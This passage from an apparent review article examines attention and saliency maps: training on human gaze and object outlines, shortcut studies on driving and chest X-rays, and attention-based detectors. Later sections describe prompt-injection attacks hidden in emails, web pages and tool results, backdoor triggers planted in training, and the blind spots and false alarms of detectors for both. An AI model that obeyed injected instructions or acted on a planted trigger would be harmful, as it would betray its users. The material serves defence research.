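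Both methods improved accuracy, but in 2020 Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan found similar improvements when they replaced the human maps with irrelevant or random regions. They concluded that the extra training objective worked as regularisation, making it harder for the systems to overfit to the common answers, rather than by teaching them to use the right regions. A simpler penalty that used no human data did almost as well as the best methods available.

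Bad targets don't always help. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, a model trained with randomly placed targets was less accurate than one with no attention training. Shrestha and colleagues used a test designed to penalize one bad habit, so almost anything that disrupted the habit could raise the score.

*From Attribution to Action* trains a classifier together with a second network that learns which parts of each image the classifier needs, and the classifier's saliency maps have to match those parts. As an unusual control, the researchers also tried two other targets for the maps: segments from a general-purpose program that divides an image into objects and regions, and the brightness of each pixel. The table gives accuracy on four collections of photographs.

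| Target for the saliency maps | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 80.3% | 99.95% | 81.8% |
| Segments | 85.5% | 77.7% | 99.80% | 79.7% |
| Brightness | 86.9% | 78.8% | 99.86% | 80.1% |
| Learned regions | 86.9% | 80.2% | 99.98% | 82.5% |

Brightness was a better target than segments on all four collections, although there is no reason to expect an object to be the brightest part of a photograph. The paper claims that both alternatives improved on training without a target, but in most cases their accuracy was lower. Learned regions did best overall, but averaged only half a percentage point higher than no target.

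The paper also trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on another. The full method beat four other methods, including ordinary training, in 8 of 12 such tests. The results average 65.9% for the full method and 64.6% for ordinary training. These tests were the paper's check of robustness, but they left out the classifiers trained on segments or brightness, so they can't show whether the improvement came from directing the classifier to the right regions.

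### Training on human gaze

Knights trained a vision transformer on human attention with a better control. The data came from SALICON, which has 10,000 training photographs and 5,000 test photographs and uses mouse movements as a proxy for gaze. Knights changed only the parts of the network that compute attention, about a third of its parameters. The training rewarded the network for matching human attention maps and for keeping its final representation of each image close to the original. A control network received the same training, except that each photograph was paired with the attention map for a different photograph.

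The network trained on the correct maps matched human attention better than the original and the control on all five measures. It also moved towards two known human preferences. The table shows how much more attention, relative to area, each gave to people and animals than to other objects, and to small objects than to large ones.

| | People | Original network | Trained on shuffled maps | Trained on correct maps |
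|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and animals over other objects | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Small objects over large ones | 0.030 | −0.007 | 0.000 | 0.009 |

Even with the correct maps, the network remained far from human levels. Shuffled maps produced about half of the increase in the first preference and two-fifths of the increase in the second. Shuffling removes the link between a map and its photograph but keeps the average pattern, including any tendency to look at the centre. Without this control, the whole change would have seemed to come from what people looked at in each photograph.

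Accuracy was practically unchanged on ordinary photographs, distorted ones, and objects seen from unusual angles or against unusual backgrounds. Knights presents this as humanlike attention "at no cost", but the change also had no measurable benefit, even on the two tests of robustness. Accuracy stayed stable partly because the training rewarded the network for keeping its final representation the same.

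That makes the experiment similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's, in which rival models gave the same answers with different attention. If the attention maps can become more like human gaze while the network represents images in much the same way as before, they don't show that its reasons have become more humanlike. Knights argues that the reversal of the preference for large objects reflects a real change in how the network represents images, because the training never referred to object size. But if people tend to look at small objects, learning to copy their maps could produce the same reversal. Testing the network before and after training, with the regions people looked at hidden, would show whether it had come to depend on them more.

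Knights repeated the procedure with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using Grad-CAM in place of attention. Its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. The training was meant to raise the correlation between its maps and people's, but the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights suggests that convolutional networks lack a separate attention mechanism that training can adjust without damaging the rest of the network. Unsuitable training settings could also explain why agreement did not improve. One network of each type is too little evidence for a general difference, and other researchers have had more success with convolutional networks.

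### Training on object outlines

In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) used outlines of the object to be classified. Their penalty is the average strength of the saliency map outside the outline minus its average strength inside. For example, averages of 0.2 outside and 0.7 inside give a penalty of −0.5, and training pushes it lower. They trained six kinds of network to distinguish breeds of cats and dogs, species of flowers, and types of breast lesion in ultrasound images. For comparison, they also trained the same networks once with no target and once with regions from CLIP, a model that links images and text. The CLIP regions were often fragmented or misplaced. The table averages the results over the 18 combinations of network and dataset.

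| Target for the saliency maps | Overlap with the object | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 85.6% |
| Regions from CLIP | 5% | 87.5% |
| Object outlines | 61% | 88.7% |

Agreement with the outlines rose greatly, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. Three of the networks that benefited were purely convolutional. But the networks trained on CLIP's regions achieved nearly two-thirds of the accuracy gain, even though their maps overlapped the object slightly less than those of networks with no target. Most of the gain therefore didn't require the maps to cover the object. Random regions would have been a better control, because CLIP's regions could still have directed the networks to useful details. The researchers also ran the comparisons with no target and with CLIP separately, so differences of a point may be noise.

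Hundal and colleagues separately tested whether the maps were faithful. In one test, they removed pixels in the order of importance given by each network's own map and recorded how fast its confidence fell. In the other, they started from a black image and restored the pixels in the same order. Networks trained on outlines did 39% better on the first test and 35% better on the second than networks trained on CLIP's regions, but only 14% and 6% better than networks with no target.

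These tests can't show whether a network trained with a target has better reasons for its answers or only a map that shows its reasons more accurately. A map that covers the whole animal will do well whenever the network needs the animal, because removing pixels in the map's order removes the animal first. A network trained without a target may have relied on the animal just as much, even though its map didn't show it. Removing the same pixels from the images given to both networks would distinguish the two possibilities.

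The researchers also tried the penalty on four simple video games. The saliency maps matched the relevant objects better, but the improvement in scores was not statistically significant. They did not test any of the classifiers on images where a known shortcut fails, so the study offers little evidence about robustness.

### Telling the gains apart

A gain in agreement shows that training has changed the map, but doesn't by itself show that the model relies more on the marked region, especially if the training objective included the map. An independent saliency method can help check that the change isn't limited to one kind of map, but only an intervention can show a change in reliance. Hu and colleagues provide the best example so far, since hiding the evidence hurt their model more with attention training than without it.

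When training on human attention maps improves a model's accuracy, the most useful controls are models given the same amount of training on other targets. If random regions help as much as the evidence, the cause is probably regularisation. If maps from other images help as much, the gain comes from what human maps have in common, such as a preference for the centre. If the correct maps do better than both, their content matters, though the model may have learned to find the object without learning which of its features to use. For example, a network can satisfy Ross and colleagues' penalty while classifying digits entirely by colour.

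Robustness is the gain most relevant to safety, but a higher score on unfamiliar images has the same possible causes as a higher score on familiar ones. The controls therefore need to be tested on unfamiliar images too, and the classifiers trained on brightness were not. A test that makes a specific shortcut fail also helps. If training on the evidence improves accuracy when the hospital tag points to the wrong diagnosis, and training on random targets does not, the model has probably learned to depend less on the tag.

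Human gaze is a poor default target by these standards. It reflects habits of human vision, such as looking at faces and the middle of a picture, and one person's gaze predicts another's only modestly. Regions that people mark for a particular question are better targets, if they include all the legitimate evidence. When marking is impractical, gaze may still help if researchers average it over many people looking for the answer to the same question.

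Training on either kind of target also makes the resulting map less useful to an auditor. Attention on the evidence is at least a weak sign of how an ordinary model works, but in a model trained to produce such maps, it may show only that the training succeeded. Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that better maps could also make a system seem trustworthy when its decisions are wrong or biased. An auditor therefore needs to know whether a model's developers trained it on attention, and should rely on a test that was not part of the training.

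## When a difference in attention is a safety matter

Few studies of attention test whether a difference between models leads to harm outside the test or misleads the people who check the models. The studies closest to real use are about driving, medical images and the security of language models, and in most of these, the decisive evidence did not come from attention.

### Predicting road accidents

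In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) asked 30 drivers and five vision-language models to predict accidents from 100 dashcam videos, half of which led to a collision. They removed the last half second of each video and divided the six seconds before it into five overlapping clips. The table shows F1 scores for the earliest and latest clips.

| | Earliest clip | Latest clip |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.46 | 0.88 |
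| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, guided by the prompt | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| InternVL-3 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| InternVL-3, guided by the prompt | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| InternVL-3, guided by human gaze | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Prompts that told the models to pay special attention to things such as the vehicle raised scores by about 7% on average. Emphasising the parts of the picture where people had looked raised scores by only about 4% for the open models and under 1% for the commercial ones. With either kind of guidance, the models still scored far below people just before the collision.

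The study measured "attention" only in the open models, using a gradient-based saliency map instead of attention weights. The researchers ranked seven kinds of object, such as vehicles, people and road surface, by how much saliency or gaze each received. People's rankings matched each other better than they matched InternVL-3's. Guidance improved the predictions but didn't noticeably change how well the model's ranking matched people's, so the study gives no reason to credit the improvement to more humanlike attention.

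Agreement between the model's attention and people's was linked to accuracy in only one of six comparisons, and in none of the three on accident videos. The link appeared with prompt guidance on videos of normal driving, where the rank correlation averaged 0.48 for clips the model judged well and 0.36 for those it judged badly. This result is weaker than it looks, because the 250 clips came from only 50 videos.

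A warning system that scored 0.67 where people score 0.88 would be a bad replacement for a driver's judgement, whatever its saliency map looked like.

An earlier virtual-reality study is harder to judge, because the models' predictions improved while their attention became less like people's. In *Seeing What Matters* (Ryu, Ju and Wallraven, 2025), 71 drivers approached a fork where one road led off a cliff, and trees suddenly blocked the safe road as they came closer. Another 30 people and several AI models then watched short clips of the approach and predicted which way the driver would go. People predicted better overall, but not in the final period before the event. They shifted their attention to important parts of the scene as the driver neared the fork, while the models' attention stayed much the same and missed key details.

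This could be a danger sign, because a model that doesn't use the trees may not detect that the safe road is blocked. But the task was to predict what the driver would do, and in the last moments the car's heading may be enough to predict that. A model that used the heading wouldn't need the trees, and its strategy would be sound for this task. The same strategy would be useless for a system that has to steer, because the heading shows the choice only after the driver has made it.

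Falling agreement with people fits both explanations, but researchers could tell them apart in virtual reality by moving the trees to the other road while keeping the car's heading the same. A model that relied on the heading would keep its prediction, and one that relied on the trees would probably change it.

A model whose attention differs from people's may even have an advantage. *A Gaze Data-based Comparative Study to Build a Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) compared a crash-prediction model with six volunteers who watched dashcam videos. The model predicted crashes 1.02 seconds earlier than the volunteers, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres in that time. Six volunteers are too few to establish the size of the lead, and early warnings help only if false alarms are rare. But if the lead is real, training the model to look where people look could reduce it.

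### Marks on chest X-rays

The hospital tag has real counterparts. In 2018, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so the source of an X-ray was a strong clue to the diagnosis. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. A network trained on both systems scored 0.93 on new X-rays from those systems and 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

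Heat maps offered a partial explanation. The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital system from the X-ray, and it was correct more than 99.9% of the time. Its heat maps highlighted, among other things, the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. This showed that the X-rays contained information that identified the hospital system, but not that the pneumonia network used it.

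The researchers got better evidence by changing the training data. When they made pneumonia equally common in both systems, the network did about as well on the third system's X-rays as on those from the first two. When they made it ten times as common in one system as in the other, the network did better on those two systems but not on the third.

In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found a similar problem in networks meant to detect COVID-19. The networks' AUROC was above 0.99 on X-rays from the same sources as the training data but fell to about 0.7 on X-rays from elsewhere. Saliency maps highlighted letter markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. The researchers then swapped markers between X-rays, which shifted the networks' output. The maps were useful because they suggested what to swap, but they wouldn't have been enough alone. Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency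 maps can highlight a hospital tag even when the network doesn't rely on it.

Shortcuts in X-rays aren't limited to visible marks, as Achara and colleagues' 2025 work on patients' sex showed.

### Injected instructions

For language models, several research groups have used attention as an alarm. One target is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that injected instructions draw the attention of certain heads away from the user's instruction. Their detector computes

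F = (1/n) Σₕ Aₕ,

where Aₕ is the share of attention that head h sends from the last token of the prompt to the user's instruction, and n is the number of heads it monitors. It raises an alarm when F falls below a threshold. If three heads normally give the instruction 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 of their attention, F is 0.6. If an injected instruction reduces these to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, F falls to 0.2, and a threshold of 0.4 would catch it.

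Hung and colleagues chose the heads using 30 random sentences, with and without a simple injected instruction. In a Llama 3 model, they kept about three of the 1,024 heads (0.3%). On one collection of prompts, the detector's AUROC was 0.986 with these heads and 0.821 when it averaged all the heads. Its AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 across five small open models and two collections of short prompts.

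In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) retested the detector on the same five kinds of model, this time including agents, which read the results of the tools they use. They also built a version that learns a separate coefficient for each head. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Test | Original, heads chosen on random sentences | Original, heads chosen on similar data | Learned coefficients, similar data |
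|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Email assistant | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Agents using single tools | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Agents handling banking and workplace messages | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On the last test, the original detector did little better than guessing. It relies on attacks lowering attention to the user's instruction, but in the smallest model, 42% of heads gave the instruction more attention under attack. The original method discards such heads, while the learned version can use them. But that test had only 51 examples, and the 95% confidence interval for the learned version's score of 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00. When Kawasaki and Lee trained the learned version on other kinds of data, it never scored above 0.65 on these tasks.

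AUROC is a poor guide to how many false alarms a user would face. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested the original detector on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens.

| Documents | False alarms on clean documents | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers for review | 43% | 3% |
| Résumés | 35% | 0% |
| Email threads | 43% | 21% |
| Code changes | 23% | 19% |

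Suppose one paper in 100 contains an injection. Among 10,000 papers, the detector would catch 97 of the 100 injections and raise about 4,260 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Yet *BASIS* (2026) reports essentially perfect AUROC for the same detector on its own tasks, which include judging whether a text is positive or negative. A detection rate therefore means little unless the reader also knows the kind of document tested and the false alarm rate.

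Detectors that read only the text have the same difficulty. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that several raised false alarms on a fifth of harmless tool outputs at their usual settings. When false alarms were limited to 1%, they missed almost every injection. The paper therefore recommends reporting the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, which would be a good standard for attention-based detectors too.

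Attention may be better for predicting whether an attack will succeed than for detecting whether one is present. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares five detectors on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. It separates successful attacks, which the model followed, from failed ones, and compares each group with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The attention detector's AUROC was 0.949 for successful attacks on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma, but only 0.691 and 0.636 for failed ones. A detector that uses the model's internal vectors showed the opposite pattern, with an AUROC on Qwen of 0.637 for successful attacks and 0.898 for failed ones.

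This makes sense, because a model has to draw on the injected text to obey it. The wording of the attacks may also have contributed. The researchers had adapted 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma until they worked, so these may have differed from the failed attacks in other ways. Only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen had been adapted like this, too few to explain the gap.

A detector can also rely on a shortcut. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined detectors that read internal vectors during long conversations. Simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the position of the message, were enough for an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. The paper didn't study attention, but a detector built on attention could make the same mistake, so tests of one should include harmless messages at the positions where attacks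 usually occur.

### Planted triggers

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, that someone planted during training. It may score the same as a clean model on an ordinary test, so accuracy can't reveal this dangerous difference.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoor triggers leave a distinctive trace in a model's attention. The model attends to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which describes the same research. This trace appears only when the trigger is present, so comparing attention on ordinary prompts could miss it. The researchers' scanner therefore first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, which often include the trigger. It then scores suspicious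 phrases by how they affect attention and how predictable they make the output.

The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft describes the scanner's false-alarm rate as low but gives no figure. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

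Other studies found similar signs of backdoors in attention. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) examines models that link images and text. Given the same prompt, a clean model attended mainly to the start marker, while a backdoored one attended to the trigger. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that heads become unusually alike when a trigger is present. For three kinds of backdoor, the 99th percentile of similarity between heads was 0.89 to 0.93 on clean inputs and 0.97 to above 0.99 on inputs with the trigger.

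A feature that reliably detects a trigger may not cause the bad behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch language when the input contains a trigger, using a method that separates their internal activity into features. Features from the attention layers detected the trigger reliably, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. Removing features from the vectors that the model carries from layer to layer could stop it. The attention features would therefore be useful for detecting triggers, but someone who wanted to repair the model would have to work on other features.

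### Unsupported answers

Attention can also help detect answers that the supplied documents don't support. Lookback Lens, a detector from 2024, measures how each head divides its attention between the supplied text and the answer the model has written so far. In certain heads, little attention to the supplied text is a warning sign.

The heads that give the warning differ between models. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For one unsupported word, the scores of heads in the same position in the two models had a correlation of 0.04.

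A mismatch of this kind can be harmless. If someone swapped two heads in the same layer, along with the weights that process their outputs, the model would compute the same answers. If head 13 were one of the two, comparing it with head 13 in the original model would show a large difference in attention, even though both models work the same way. Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed their detector to ignore the order of heads within a layer.

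The researchers trained the new detector on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this for each of the six. Its average AUROC was 0.694, compared with 0.515 for Lookback Lens under the same conditions. Part of the gain came from the probabilities that the model gave to its own words, which the new detector also uses. It scored 0.656 without these probabilities and 0.645 with them alone, so adding attention raised the score by about 0.05. The researchers used another language model to label some of the answers as supported or unsupported, so the scores contain some labelling error.

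Detectors can do much better on a model they were trained on. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) cites an AUROC of 0.889 on trivia questions for a detector that uses attention maps. But high scores don't establish that such detectors measure whether the model used the evidence. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that several of them, including Lookback Lens, may work largely by picking up attention sinks. Sinks in the answer often accompany unsupported statements, and a sink in the prompt can attract a lot of attention even when the model doesn't use the document well.

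### Choosing between two models

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models that flag pneumonia on chest X-rays. Both get 90% right on the same 1,000 X-rays. Model A's saliency maps concentrate on the lungs, while model B's often peak on a tag that shows which clinic took the X-ray. The table shows two ways this could turn out. All the numbers are invented.

| Check | Harmless outcome | Harmful outcome |
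|---|---|---|
| X-rays on which A and B disagree | 60 | 100 |
| X-rays only B gets wrong | 30 | 50 |
| Of these, X-rays with a misleading tag | 4 | 44 |
| B's answers that change when tags are swapped | 12 | 310 |
| B's answers that change when background patches are swapped | 10 | 12 |
| Accuracy of A and B at a hospital without tags | 88% and 88% | 88% and 71% |
| Pneumonias missed there by A and B, out of 200 | 30 and 31 | 30 and 140 |

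The hospital starts by comparing the answers X-ray by X-ray, which is more useful here than a single number for shared errors. In the harmful outcome, 44 of the 50 X-rays that only B gets wrong have a misleading tag, such as a healthy person's X-ray with a tag from a clinic that has many pneumonia patients. In the harmless outcome, the tags explain few of B's errors.

Next, the hospital replaces each tag with one from a clinic where pneumonia is much more or much less common. As a control, it swaps background patches of the same size. If B ignores the tag, both swaps should change about the same number of answers, as in the harmless outcome. In the harmful outcome, swapping the tag changes 310 answers, while swapping the background changes only 12. The hospital should run the same test on A, because attention on the lungs can be misleading too.

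The swap shows that B relies on the tag, but the harm depends on where the hospital will use the model. The hospital therefore tests both models on another 1,000 X-rays, 200 of them showing pneumonia, from a second hospital, which doesn't use tags. Suppose B misses 140 of the pneumonia cases and A misses 30. If a radiologist reads every X-ray and the model is used only to set the reading order, B's 110 extra misses would mean delays. If the model's output determines who is sent home, they could leave 110 more people with untreated pneumonia. Using B only at clinics with familiar tags would reduce the immediate risk, but the risk could return if the hospital used B at a new clinic or if a clinic changed its tags.

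In the harmless outcome, B's maps probably peaked on the tag because of a quirk of the saliency method. The hospital could then choose between the models on price, speed or the kinds of error each makes. The main danger would have been that the hospital rejected a sound model because of a misleading map.

### Who can run the checks

The hospital can compare the models, swap the tags and test X-rays from elsewhere using only the models' answers, so it can run these tests on a commercial model whose weights are secret. The tests also require suitable X-rays and reliable diagnoses, which may be harder to get than access to the model.

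Reading attention requires access to the model's internal computation, which anyone with the technical means can get if the model's weights are public. Software normally discards attention weights as it runs, so reading them takes some extra memory and time. In one test by Kawasaki and Lee, keeping the full attention tables for a 2,048-token prompt raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, though their detectors need only one row of each table. Bar-Shalom and colleagues report that their monitor slowed a 13-billion-parameter model by 6% to 8%.

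Usually only the developer of a closed model can read its attention, so outsiders sometimes ask the model to generate a saliency map instead. *Comparing human gaze and vision language model attention* found that maps generated by commercial models broadly matched where people looked in safety-relevant scenes. But such a map is another answer from the model, so it could be plausible without reflecting which parts of the image the model used.

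Hung and colleagues suggest that developers could share summary figures, such as the average attention to the user's instruction, without releasing the weights. Customers could then run this kind of alarm themselves, but they would have to trust that the developer had computed the figures correctly and on the model they were using. An evaluator with access to the weights could check both.
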